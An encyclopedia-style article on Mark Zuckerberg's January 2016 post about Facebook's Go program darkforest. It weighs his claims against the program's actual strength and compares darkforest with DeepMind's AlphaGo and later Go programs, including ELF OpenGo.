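# Mark Zuckerberg's January 2016 post on Facebook's Go program, and the AlphaGo announcement that followed

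## What Zuckerberg wrote and what it predicted

Late on 26 January 2016, California time, Facebook's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted a short message and a video about the board game Go. He wrote that scientists were "getting close" to teaching computers to win at it, and presented a program by Yuandong Tian, a Facebook researcher. About ten hours later, a rival laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced in Google's *AlphaGo* that its program of that name had beaten a professional player, Fan Hui, by five games to none. The match had taken place the previous October, so part of the progress Zuckerberg forecast had already happened but was not yet public.

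### Go, its ranks and the two laboratories

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones, and removes it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more territory at the end wins. Go has few rules, but a player has about 250 moves to choose from on an average turn, compared with about 35 in chess. After each side has moved once, there are nearly 130,000 possible positions in Go and 400 in chess.

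Go positions are also hard to score. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is ahead by counting the pieces, but in Go one added stone can completely change the value of the position, as Tian and Zhu (2015) noted in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. Searching many moves ahead and scoring the final positions had worked for chess, but Go had too many moves to search and no reliable way to score the results. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) recalled in *Go-bot, Go* that Go players kept beating programs after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Many people had assumed after that match that programs would in time win at any game. In 2006, the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom made a real advance with his program Crazy Stone, which used a new method called Monte Carlo tree search. The method explores promising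 lines of play and judges them by the results of many simulated games. With it, programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

Go players can describe that strength fairly precisely using ranks. On KGS, an online Go server that ranks both people and programs, a beginner starts at 30 kyu, works down to 1 kyu, and then climbs from 1 dan to 9 dan. According to KGS's *Rating System*, the server computes these ranks from a player's ranked games over the last 180 days. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan (written 1p to 9p), with ranks awarded by professional organisations.

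Among amateurs, each rank of difference is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts down before play starts. A 2 dan should give a 3 kyu four stones to make the game even. Amateur and professional ranks do not form one continuous scale. In *Dan and Kyu ranks*, the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association, calls professional ranks "incomparably stronger" than amateur ones. In early 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a leading Japanese professional, Norimoto Yoda, but with a four-stone handicap.

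Both companies came to Go through general AI research. Facebook's effort started in 2013, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*. Its laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), worked on broad problems under the computer scientist Yann LeCun, while other groups built features for users. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Robohub's *Google's Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games*. In early 2015, DeepMind's researchers made news with a program that learned to play old arcade games from pixels.

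### The post, claim by claim

Zuckerberg's message is about 160 words long, and the full text is in the British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*. It opens by saying that Go is among the last games in which the best human players "can still beat" the best programs. In *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win*, Ben Guarino describes this as a claim that Zuckerberg "likely knew was wrong", because Google's news was hours away. The charge depends heavily on counting Fan Hui, the European champion, among the best players in the world. A program that beats one professional has reached professional level, but a stronger player may still be able to beat it.

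Zuckerberg then wrote that scientists had been trying to teach computers to win at Go "for 20 years". That figure is far too low. Albert Zobrist wrote the first program able to beat an absolute beginner in 1968. Less than three months before Zuckerberg's post, Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, correctly wrote in Facebook's *Teaching machines to see and understand* of "close to five decades" of work.

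Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook had built its program in the previous six months is better supported. Tian and Zhu opened their first version, darkforest, to the public on KGS on 31 August 2015. In the spring of 2016, Tian wrote in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016) that the whole project was eight to nine months old, with only three or four months of concentrated work.

Zuckerberg wrote that the program could move "in as fast as 0.1 seconds" and was still as good as earlier systems that had taken years to build. Tian explained that the neural network takes 0.1 seconds when it plays alone, scoring every point on the board and playing the legal move with the highest score, without any search. Facebook's strongest version did search, and it took 13 seconds a move. Tian and Zhu placed this slower version level with the best existing programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone. No program had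 both the speed and the top-level strength, though a reader of the post would naturally assume that one did.

Still, the sentence is true if "previous systems" means good programs rather than the best ones. The network alone held a rank of 3 dan on KGS, and according to Tian, any program that had reached that level on a single machine by traditional methods had taken years to build. In *Facebook is developing a Go AI*, a thread on a Go players' forum, a member called Uberdude found the speed claim "ironic" because Facebook's program had just lost tournament games by running out of time.

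Zuckerberg then described the method as a search that "models every possible move", combined with a pattern matching system from Facebook's computer vision team. The wording comes almost unchanged from Schroepfer (2015), in *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research*. It fairly summarizes the two components but misdescribes the search. Go is hard because no program could model every move, and Facebook's program looked only at the three or five moves that its network ranked highest.

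Zuckerberg's friendly remark in the post that Tian "sits about 20 feet from my desk" also gives some idea of the scale of the work. The paper has two authors, Tian and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University, and Tian later described darkforest as an exploratory project that one researcher had begun on personal initiative. Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* contrasted that lone researcher with the 20 co-authors on DeepMind's AlphaGo article.

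Zuckerberg also linked to the paper, so readers could check his post against it. In the paper, Tian and Zhu gave the ranks, opponents and hardware that the post left out. They claimed to have matched the best Go programs, but still called competing with top human players a long-term goal.

### What "getting close" could mean

The only forward-looking statement in the post is "We're getting close". Zuckerberg gave no date or probability, and he named no test that could prove the statement wrong, such as an opponent, a number of games or a rule about handicap stones. "To win at Go" presumably meant beating the "best human players" of his opening sentence, since programs had been beating most amateurs for years. "Close" could mean either soon or within a few ranks of the top, and a program can stay a few ranks below the top for a long time.

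It is unclear who Zuckerberg means by "we" at first. The previous sentence is about scientists and their 20 years of trying, which suggests he means the whole field, but the later "we" in "we've built an AI" can only mean Facebook.

Most reporters took Zuckerberg's words to be about Facebook's own work. Business Insider's *Facebook and Google are in a race to build an AI* (2016), which appeared before Google's announcement and so was written without hindsight, reported that Facebook had created a system that was "getting close" to beating the best humans. Trusted Reviews' *Facebook trains AI to beat humans at ancient Go board game* and The Next Web's *Google trumps Facebook in building AI that can win at Go* (2016) read the post the same way. A university archive files the post as Zuckerberg (2016), *Zuckerberg Facebook post and video about FB's AI Progress on Go*, with an abstract that has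 no subject: "Nearing the ability to beat a master human player."

The post can therefore be right or wrong in three separate ways:

- (a) The field as a whole was close to top human play.
- (b) Facebook's own program was close to top human play.
- (c) The best human players were still ahead of every program when Zuckerberg wrote.

If Facebook's program was close, then so was the field, but the field could also be close because of somebody else's work while Facebook remained far behind. The claim that humans were still ahead was about one evening in January 2016 rather than the future, though only later matches could provide good evidence on it. Whether Zuckerberg was right depends on which of these claims is meant.

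### What other people expected

"Getting close" was a bold claim compared with most opinion at the time. Tian wrote afterwards that people had expected programs to need at least another 10 to 30 years to catch the top professionals. In 2014 a reporter asked Coulom, who was as well placed as anyone to know, when a program would win without a handicap. He said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. His forecast is much easier to check than Zuckerberg's because it gives a timeframe and a condition. The reporter thought even ten years might be too optimistic. Almost all programmers thought computers would eventually overtake the best humans, but many people in the Go community were sceptical.

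Facebook's entry into Go changed few minds at first. In early November 2015 Schroepfer announced that the company's program was already level with other published systems and "as good as a very strong human player". The second claim was generous, and none of Facebook's programs yet had a KGS rank. Late that month, the version that had been online since August settled between 1 kyu and 1 dan, and a newer one at 2 dan. Tian and Zhu put the strongest amateurs at 7 dan on the same scale. Schroepfer was describing a version with search, which might have been somewhat better, but Kierulf (2015), in *Go at Facebook*, judged the paper's early results with search "a mixed bag".

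Schroepfer was more careful elsewhere. The technology chief told reporters that the Go work was "super early", according to the American Go E-Journal's *Facebook Tackles Go With “Deep Learning” AI* (2015), and the longer version of the announcement acknowledged that the best humans were still better than the best programs. Zuckerberg's January post dropped the comparison with a very strong human and kept only the one with other programs. It was therefore more modest about what Facebook had measured than Schroepfer's post was, but it added the forecast.

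Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, gave reasons for doubt. In the time a neural network takes to evaluate one position, a conventional program can play out about 3,000 simulated games, and Kierulf was not sure the evaluation was worth the lost simulations. Kierulf also argued that pattern recognition suits shallow problems, while Go is deep and needs lookahead. Kierulf saw no threat to Zen and Crazy Stone as long as Facebook and Google kept to general methods, but wrote that "it will get interesting" if the two companies set out to beat the strongest humans and accepted solutions specific to Go.

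Demis Hassabis of DeepMind knew more and was hinting at it. In an interview dated 21 October 2015, the Italian games expert Dario De Toffoli suggested to him that there might be a surprise about Go, and Hassabis answered, "I think in a few months there will be quite a big surprise" (De Toffoli (2015), *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*). The remark reached the wider press in November, in slightly different words and as part of an interview with the Royal Society, as in the American Go E-Journal's *Google’s Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He’s Cracked Go* (2015). The transcript is dated about two weeks before Facebook announced its Go program, so the remark did not originate as a reply to Facebook, although some reporters presented it as Google's reply. Business Insider reported Hassabis as saying that DeepMind was very close to beating the best players, but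 in the quoted words he promised only a surprise, without saying what it was.

In December 2015 Coulom called Facebook's results "very spectacular" and expected that some combination of neural networks and tree search would eventually master Go. He had heard the hint and thought Google would take a significant step, but he doubted it would produce a program that could beat the top players so soon.

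## How darkforest worked and how strong it was

Coulom expected some combination of neural networks and tree search to master Go, and Facebook had built such a combination, though its program began as a neural network alone. According to Synced's *Ready, Set, Go! Meet Yuandong Tian*, Tian had hardly ever played Go when he asked an intern, Yan Zhu, in May 2015 to help build a program from scratch. Zhu, an amateur player, thought a beginner would struggle to judge the problem, but Tian thought the program should depend on data rather than on its makers' skill. After Zhu's internship ended in August, Tian carried on alone. He later added the tree search, with help from a former Facebook engineer who spread it over many machines.

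### The policy network

A policy network takes a Go position and scores each possible next move. Tian and Zhu treated this as a problem of image recognition. A colour photograph gives a computer three numbers for every pixel, for red, green and blue. Their best network takes 25 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, in 25 layers called channels:

- Three channels mark the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points.
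- Six count each group's liberties, the empty points next to it. A group with one liberty left is about to be captured.
- Two record how long each stone has been on the board. After t moves the value is e^(−0.1t), which starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after ten moves, so recent fighting stands out.
- Nine give the opponent's rank.
- Four describe the edge, the distance from the centre and which player's stones are nearer.
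- One marks a ko, a point where the rules forbid a player to recapture at once, because the two sides could otherwise take the same stone back and forth forever.

These numbers pass through 12 convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across the board, and a filter produces a high value wherever its pattern occurs. Early layers pick out small shapes, and later layers combine them into larger ones. The output is a probability for every point on the board.

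The filters got their patterns from recorded human games. In training, the network predicted the next move in a position from one of these games, and the software then adjusted the filters slightly to make the human's move more probable. The first version, darkforest, learned from about 145,000 games played on KGS. Its successors learned from a collection of about 75,000 professional games, yet they were stronger. Tian and Zhu suspected that the KGS games were noisier. Training took about two weeks on one machine with four graphics processors (GPUs).

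The main new idea was to train the network to predict three moves instead of one: the player's next move, the opponent's reply and the player's move after that. The program uses only the first prediction when it plays, but the other two give the network more to learn from in each position. Against Pachi, an open-source Go program, networks trained to predict two or three moves had win rates 10 to 15 percentage points higher than a network trained to predict one. Predicting more than three moves added little.

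Yet the extra training barely improved the prediction of human moves. The new networks predicted the human's next move about 57% of the time, 2 percentage points better than an earlier network by Chris Maddison and colleagues. Most moves in a game are routine, so a program can predict nearly every move and still lose because it misses the one or two that matter. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to strength, and game results are better evidence.

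### Adding search

The network alone never looks ahead. Monte Carlo tree search does, by building a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Follow a line of moves through the tree as it stands.
2. At the end of that line, add a new position.
3. From there, play a rollout, one simulated game that runs quickly to the end.
4. Add the result to the record of every position along the line.

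*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's article on AlphaGo, explains that the estimates become more accurate as the simulations accumulate.

In step 1 the program must divide its effort between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. The usual rule, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of m/n + c√(ln N / n), where n is the number of simulations that tried the move, m is the number of those it won, N is the total number of simulations for all moves in that position, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 simulations and a second has won 5 of 10. With c = 1, they score about 0.82 and 1.19, so the program tries the second move next, despite its lower win rate.

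With hundreds of legal moves at every turn, the search tree grows too wide to explore deeply. In darkfmcts3, the version with search, the network limited the search to its top three or five moves, so the search could never find a good move that the network ranked sixth. As an example, Tian later cited a move that the Korean champion Lee Sedol played against AlphaGo in March 2016, which darkforest's network ranked 31st.

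The rollouts were cruder than the network. Their moves came from simple rules modelled on Pachi's, such as small patterns of three by three points and a check for stones about to be captured. One machine could play about 16,000 rollouts a second, while four GPUs could evaluate 128 positions in 0.2 seconds, or 640 a second. Each network evaluation therefore took about as long as 25 rollouts. Kierulf's figure of 3,000 appears to come from treating the time for the whole batch of 128 as the time for a single position.

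Kierulf was right, though, that the search results in November were mixed. With 1,000 rollouts a move, darkforest plus search beat darkforest alone in 90% of games. But the same search lowered the win rate of the strongest network, darkfores2, against Pachi from 94.3% to 80.4%, and the rate recovered, to 95.5%, only with 5,000 rollouts. Tian and Zhu suggested that search helped in local fights but could harm the network's good whole-board play unless it had enough rollouts. By January they were using 75,000 rollouts.

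### Results against programs and people

In the cleanest tests, the network played without search against open-source programs that did search. In the second version of their paper, the one Zuckerberg linked to, Tian and Zhu reported that darkfores2 won 94.3% of games against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts a move and 72.6% at 100,000. It also won about 90% against Fuego at 100,000 rollouts. The figures were averages over three sets of 100 games, and both opponents could keep searching while the network chose its move. At 100,000 rollouts, Maddison's network had won only 11% of games against Pachi and 12.5% against Fuego.

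These were large gains, but over opponents well below the top. Silver and colleagues give Pachi's rank on KGS as 2 dan. For a comparison with the leading programs, the KGS ranks are more useful:

| Program | How it played | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|
| darkforest | network alone | 1 to 2 dan (estimate from free games, November 2015) |
| Pachi | search, 100,000 rollouts a move | 2 dan |
| darkfores2 | network alone, 0.1 seconds a move | 3 dan |
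| darkfmcts3 | network and search, 75,000 rollouts, about 13 seconds a move | 5 dan |
| Zen | search, 15 seconds a move | 6 dan (2012) |

The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* gives Zen's rank. At a similar pace, Facebook's best program in January 2016 was one rank below where Zen had been almost four years earlier, and it needed 44 GPUs to play that fast.

Ranked games are a better measure of the program's strength than the earlier free games, which overstated it. An intermediate version, darkfores1, won 20 of 29 free games against 2 dan players and 18 of 29 against 3 dan players, which would suggest a rank above 3 dan, but it settled at 2 dan in ranked play. Tian and Zhu had warned that people might not give a free game their full attention.

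A public rank also tests whether people can learn to beat a program. According to computer-go.info, which lists games between people and programs, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine handicap stones or more against it. Randomness in the rollouts has made this harder since about 2008. A network that always plays its top-scoring move lacks that protection, because it plays the same move whenever a position recurs. Darkfores2 held a steady 3 dan under those conditions, which makes its rank more convincing than a handful of exhibition games would be.

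Facebook's program darkfmcts3 played only two games against professionals, both with four stones against a Korean 6 dan, and each side won once. The leading programs were doing no better. According to computer-go.info, Zen won one of five games against professionals with four stones in 2015. In November of that year, DolBaram lost to a Chinese 7 dan professional with four stones and again with five, before winning with six. Two games are too few to rank Facebook's program against these rivals, but they give a rough idea of how far all of them were from professional strength.

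### The January tournament

On 10 January 2016, darkfmcts3 played in the monthly KGS tournament for programs and finished third of eight. Zen and DolBaram each won six of their seven games, and darkfmcts3 won five. Tian later wrote that darkfmcts3 had nearly won the tournament.

Tian and Zhu's paper mentions a game that the program lost because of a bug in its time management. *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), the tournament report, lists darkfmcts3's only two losses, both on time. It had a won position against Zen when its clock ran out, but the report's writer thought it was probably losing to DolBaram anyway. A win over Zen would have given it six wins, level with DolBaram. To win the title outright, it would also have had to beat DolBaram. "Nearly" is fair, but the bug alone didn't keep Facebook from first place.

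The time limits help explain how a computer could run out of time. KGS (2016) gave each program 29 minutes, then overtime in which it had to play ten moves every 30 seconds. At 13 seconds a move, a program would use up its main time in about 134 moves and then have to play more than four times as fast. The network could have supplied a legal move in a tenth of a second, so the problem was in the code that decided when to stop searching.

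The winning position against Zen is the best evidence that Facebook had caught up with the leading programs, but it comes from one game, and the hardware was unequal. Darkfmcts3 ran on ten machines with GPUs, while Zen ran on four ordinary computers with 64 processor cores in total and DolBaram ran on one 18-core machine rented from Amazon.

### What the program did badly

Tian and Zhu acknowledged that the network had a good sense of the whole board and made natural-looking shapes, but often misjudged whether a group of stones would live or die. It usually lost by letting a large group die, either in a race to capture or by failing to make two eyes, the separate enclosed spaces that keep a group safe. Less often it lost to a ladder, a chase across the board that ends in capture at the edge. People can easily predict how a ladder will end, so strong players seldom play one out in recorded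 games. One KGS player of about 3 or 4 dan said that the program played like a human but was "a bit weak in local tactics".

Tian described more weaknesses in the spring of 2016. The network fought over kos however little they were worth, so an opponent could use a small one as a distraction and save a large group elsewhere. It also sometimes abandoned a local fight for no good reason. Tian compared its play to the moves a strong player makes without thinking, and attributed the problem to its lack of any judgement about who was winning.

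Search was supposed to supply that judgement, but it depended on the rollouts, which could also be wrong. Even in the spring, after more work, Tian put their error rate at about 26% in positions past move 280, when a game is nearly over. The programmers of Zen and Crazy Stone told Tian that they had spent years collecting rules for such situations and knew no good way to learn them automatically from games. So some of the years spent building earlier systems had gone into the part of the game where Facebook's program was weak.

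### The post against the record

Of the "previous systems" the post mentioned, the 0.1-second version beat Pachi and Fuego but was well behind Zen and Crazy Stone. The gap can be measured in Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the share of games each is expected to win. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank on KGS with roughly 230 points, which means the stronger player wins 79% of the games. A 3 dan program is three ranks, or about 690 points, below a 6 dan and would win about one game in fifty against it.

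The slower version comes much closer. A 5 dan should win about one game in five against a 6 dan, and the tournament suggests that darkfmcts3 may have been better than that. In November, Tian and Zhu had written that they were "still way behind" the commercial programs. That month, according to the American Go E-Journal (2015), Schroepfer told reporters that Facebook's system could already beat programs built only with traditional AI techniques. His claim was too broad then, but it was at least arguable by January.

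The post also gave the impression that Facebook had done in six months what had taken others years. A member of the Go forum, in *Facebook is developing a Go AI*, asked whether the researchers had worked in isolation or had built on earlier programs. They had built on public game records, Maddison's work on move prediction, standard tree search, and rollout rules modelled on Pachi's. Their main additions were the three-move training and a much stronger network.

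The best argument for "getting close" is how fast Facebook's programs improved. They rose from 1 or 2 dan in November to 5 dan in January, three or four ranks in about two months. Another two months at that rate would have taken them to 8 or 9 dan, the top of the KGS scale. But much of the rise came from adding search and a large number of GPUs, which a team can do only once. Facebook was also catching up with programs that had nearly stopped improving. Zen had used search for years, and according to Synced it was no better than 6 dan in 2015, so it had gained little or nothing on the KGS scale since 2012.

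The network itself was a less visible reason for optimism. Tian judged that three-move training had made it about as good as the policy network that DeepMind improved by having it play against itself. Without search, DeepMind's network won 85% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts and darkfores2 won 72.6%, which partly supports his judgment. One researcher and an intern had come fairly close to matching one of AlphaGo's main parts. But they had no value network, a second network that estimates from a position alone who is likely to win, and their rollouts were a poor substitute.

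## How the forecast turned out

### AlphaGo against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo had both a value network and good rollouts, and its results soon showed how close the field was to top human play. According to Google, DeepMind invited Fan Hui to its London office, where he and the program played five formal games behind closed doors from 5 to 9 October 2015. Each side had an hour, then 30 seconds a move. AlphaGo won the first game by 2.5 points, and Fan Hui resigned the other four. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

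Fan Hui was a 2 dan professional, ranked about 633rd in the world. Leading players who studied the games disagreed about AlphaGo's level. Lee Sedol put it at the top of the amateur scale and thought he could give it a handicap of one or two stones. Of two Chinese players, Ke Jie compared it to a candidate for professional rank, and Shi Yue thought it was already at professional level.

Lee, a 9 dan with 18 international titles, played AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. They played without a handicap, and each side had two hours plus three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. The top-ranked player in the world at the time was Ke Jie, whom AlphaGo beat 3–0 in May 2017, according to computer-go.info. The field was close whichever match is used as the test. The match with Lee ended seven weeks after Zuckerberg's post and the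 one with Ke Jie took place sixteen months after it, when experts had expected ten years or more.

### Whether the best humans were still ahead

Zuckerberg also wrote that the best human players "can still beat" the best programs. AlphaGo's October win over Fan Hui doesn't disprove this, because Fan was not one of the best players. Whether the claim was true depends on how strong AlphaGo was in late January, and it played no public match between October and March.

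The October version was probably weaker than Lee. Fan Hui won two of five informal games against it the same week, at a faster pace. In 2017, Andy Okun reported from the match with Ke Jie that David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, had said the March version could give the October version a three-stone handicap. Even if that figure is too high, Lee won a game against the March version and would have had much better chances against the earlier one. By late January, DeepMind had had more than three months to improve the program, and it may have caught up with Lee. Taken literally, though, Zuckerberg's sentence was still true in March, because one of the best human players beat the best program once.

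### Darkforest in Tokyo

Facebook's program competed a few days after the Seoul match in the UEC Cup, an annual tournament for Go programs at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. On the first day, 32 programs played seven rounds. Darkforest, as the organisers listed it, came eighth with five wins and lost to Zen and Crazy Stone, according to Yamashita (2016), in *UEC cup 1st day result*. The next day it reached the knockout final, where it lost to Zen again.

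More of darkforest's rivals used neural networks than in the autumn. Yamashita thought that all of the top eight did, except perhaps DolBaram. Tian counted six of the eight finalists, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and attributed the change to darkforest's success on KGS. The timing fits his explanation for at least one program, CGI, which won all seven of its games on the first day. Its programmers began work on their network in December 2015, after Tian and Zhu's paper and before DeepMind's article, but Maddison's earlier paper could have prompted them just as well.

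The winner and the runner-up each earned a game on 23 March against Koichi Kobayashi, a Japanese 9 dan professional. The games used Japanese rules, with 30 minutes per player and then 30 seconds a move, and both programs started with three handicap stones. Darkforest resigned after 231 moves, while Zen won by 4.5 points, according to *Densei matches*. Tian put the gap between darkforest and Kobayashi at three stones. Darkforest's loss suggests the gap was, if anything, larger, though one game can't settle the number. Kobayashi was also 63 and past his peak, so darkforest was probably even further behind Lee Sedol.

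Darkforest's results that summer were similar. In Vancouver in July, it lost to a 9 dan and a 6 dan professional despite receiving two stones from each. In August it lost to Andy Liu, a 1 dan professional, despite receiving three. But it also beat two amateur 6 dans after giving each two stones. It therefore played at the level of a very strong amateur and still needed a large handicap against professionals. Tian and Zhu had already revised their paper after DeepMind's announcement, adding "except for AlphaGo" to the claim that darkfmcts3 was on a par with the best programs.

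The games with Kobayashi also help explain why many people had expected a long wait. Programs had played similar games each year since 2013, and Uberdude (2016), in *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*, thought Zen's win roughly continued their earlier pace. A program had won with four stones in each of the first three years, and Zen had now won with three. At one stone every three years, programs would have been able to play without a handicap in about 2025, close to Coulom's 2014 guess of ten years. Such forecasts were reasonable projections from the programs people knew, but AlphaGo improved much faster.

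Other programs then improved faster too. Later in 2016 Zen won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a 9 dan. In March 2017 Zen and a Chinese program, FineArt, both beat the 7 dan Ichiriki Ryo without a handicap. These rivals reached professional strength about a year after AlphaGo's match with Lee, and their developers had DeepMind's article to learn from. Facebook had released darkforest's code in June 2016, according to Synced.

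### Why AlphaGo was so much stronger

AlphaGo and darkfmcts3 both combined a policy network with Monte Carlo tree search. In the spring of 2016, Tian traced the difference in strength to AlphaGo's value network, better rollouts and more flexible search. Hardware was not the main reason, since AlphaGo could run on one machine with eight GPUs at five seconds a move, while darkfmcts3 used 44 GPUs and 13 seconds a move.

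DeepMind trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game played by its policy networks. Positions a move or two apart in the same game look almost the same and have the same winner, so a network trained on many positions from one game tends to memorise the game. A policy network trained on human moves played the first part of each game, to keep the games varied. The software then made a random move and saved the position. A stronger network, improved through self-play, finished the game to determine the winner.

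This training is difficult because one result per game gives the network very little to learn from. In Tian's experience, a value network hardly learned unless its early layers were copied from a policy network.

DeepMind measured what each part contributed by removing parts and having the resulting versions play a tournament. Tian reproduced the ratings, which include these:

| Parts in use on a single machine | Elo rating |
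|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone | 1,517 |

Without the value network, AlphaGo had the same main parts as darkfmcts3, and its rating fell by 474 points. A player rated d points below another should win 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of their games, so this version should win about 6% of its games against the full AlphaGo.

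Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, or about two amateur ranks at roughly 230 points a rank. Tian placed this version at 7 to 8 dan, the top amateur level, which is two or three ranks above Facebook's darkfmcts3 at 5 dan. So the value network explains only part of the gap between the programs. The policy network, which Facebook had nearly matched, mattered more than either of the other parts, since removing it lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points.

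The table also shows that rollouts alone evaluated positions better than the value network alone, and that the two worked best together. Tian thought the value network helped most in the calm early part of a game, and that rollouts helped most in complicated fights over whether groups of stones would survive.

All these ratings come from versions of AlphaGo playing each other, so they may be misleading. If every version has the same weakness, they may all fail to exploit it, and the ratings won't reflect it, but a human opponent might exploit it. DeepMind's team rated the March version at about 4,500, and Tian calculated that at this rating it should win at least 99% of its games against Lee. Lee won one of the five games, though even at exactly 99% he would have had only about a 5% chance of winning any.

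Ratings can also inflate when each new version plays only the one before it, because a win raises the new version's rating even if it has become worse against older versions (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*). The 6% figure is therefore a fair estimate for games between those two versions of AlphaGo, but weaker evidence of how much the value network helped against people.

#### Rollouts and search

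AlphaGo's rollouts took about two microseconds a move, roughly a thousand times faster than its policy network. They predicted only 24% of expert moves, compared with 57% for the network, but a program that combined them with search and used no neural networks still reached 3 dan. Tian tried to reproduce the rollouts in February and March 2016. His version predicted about 30% of moves, but the whole program still fell short of AlphaGo's level. In an earlier attempt, Tian and Zhu had found that similar rollouts worked less well in their program than Pachi's handwritten rules. Prediction accuracy was a poor guide there too, because a rollout mainly has to get the life and death of each group right.

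DeepMind had not published the details of its rollout patterns, so Tian could not tell what he was missing. Experience may have been part of the difference, since one of AlphaGo's two lead authors, Aja Huang, had studied under Coulom and had already written two strong Go programs.

AlphaGo's search gave lower priority to moves its network ranked low, whereas darkfmcts3's discarded them. AlphaGo's exploration bonus for a move was proportional to P√N/(1 + n), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move, n is the number of simulations that had tried it, and N is the total number of simulations for the position. Suppose that after 10,000 simulations the favourite has a probability of 40% and 5,000 tries, while another move has a probability of 1% and no tries. The untried move's bonus is about 125 times the favourite's, which strongly favours trying it.

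Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that policy networks rated very unlikely. Tian suspected that AlphaGo had not searched the move deeply enough in its minute of thinking time. For more than ten moves afterwards, AlphaGo still estimated that it was winning easily. Tian thought the value network was probably at fault, because it was trained on games between networks that themselves often misjudged life and death.

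#### The difference in effort

According to Tian, DeepMind's team had worked on AlphaGo for 18 months by the spring of 2016, about twice as long as he had worked on darkforest, and at least four or five of the AlphaGo paper's 20 authors had spent years on Go programs. This makes darkforest's results more impressive, but it also counts against reading "we're getting close" as a forecast about Facebook, since the company was not making the kind of effort that had produced AlphaGo.

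### Facebook's second program

Facebook eventually built a program that beat the best players, using a method that DeepMind published in October 2017. DeepMind's new program, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules alone, without any human games. Its single network gave both move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. As the program played itself, a search guided by the network found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to give those moves higher probabilities and to predict the actual winners. In the spring of 2016, when DeepMind had only announced that it would try learning without human games, Tian expected this to be extremely hard.

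Early in 2018, Tian and colleagues set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. They released the result, ELF OpenGo, on 2 May. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reported that it had already won all 14 of its games against four top professionals. The final record was 20–0, with five games against each player. Tian and colleagues list the four as Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world.

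The conditions favoured the humans. The program ran on a single GPU and had 50 seconds a move, while the professionals could think for as long as they liked. Most games lasted three to four hours, and one lasted more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered a significant bonus for a win.

Twenty straight wins is strong evidence, because a program with an 86% chance of winning each game would win twenty in a row only about one time in twenty. ELF OpenGo still had trouble with ladders, as darkforest had, and its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly during these games, but none of the professionals could hold on to an advantage.

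Facebook therefore had a program stronger than top professionals a little over two years after Zuckerberg's post. That was quick by the standards of 2016, but the program owed more to DeepMind's published research than to darkforest. Others soon improved on it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo and won 246 of 400 games against it in one match. Today the leading Go programs can run on a home computer and are far stronger than any human in normal play.

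## The timing of the post and how it was received

Zuckerberg's post appeared in January 2016, about ten hours before Google's announcement. Nobody could yet check his forecast against later matches, and many reporters judged the post by its timing instead. Some suspected that he had heard the news and wanted to publish first.

### The sequence in two time zones

Google told journalists about AlphaGo under an embargo, which let them see the news early if they held their stories until a set time. It did so on 25 January, according to *No Go*, a pseudonymous column in The Guardian (HAL 90210, 2016). Some of the column's dates conflict, so this date is less certain than the times below, most of which come from time stamps.

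| Event | California | London |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zhu submit their revised paper | Monday 25 January, 23:17 | Tuesday 26 January, 07:17 |
| Zuckerberg posts | Tuesday 26 January, shortly before midnight | Wednesday 27 January, shortly before 08:00 |
| Coulom tells other Go programmers about AlphaGo's win | Wednesday 27 January, 09:16 | Wednesday 27 January, 17:16 |
| Google makes its announcement | Wednesday 27 January, about 10:00 | Wednesday 27 January, about 18:00 |
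| Tian congratulates DeepMind | Wednesday 27 January, 17:21 | Thursday 28 January, 01:21 |

The time of the post comes from Guarino, who covered it for Inverse. The time of the announcement comes from Clark (2016), *Google Computers Defeat Human Players at 2,500-Year-Old Board Game of Go*, a Bloomberg story stamped 10:00 a.m. Pacific time. Go programmers on one mailing list heard about 45 minutes earlier, when Coulom's message *Game Over* (2016) gave them a link to DeepMind's video.

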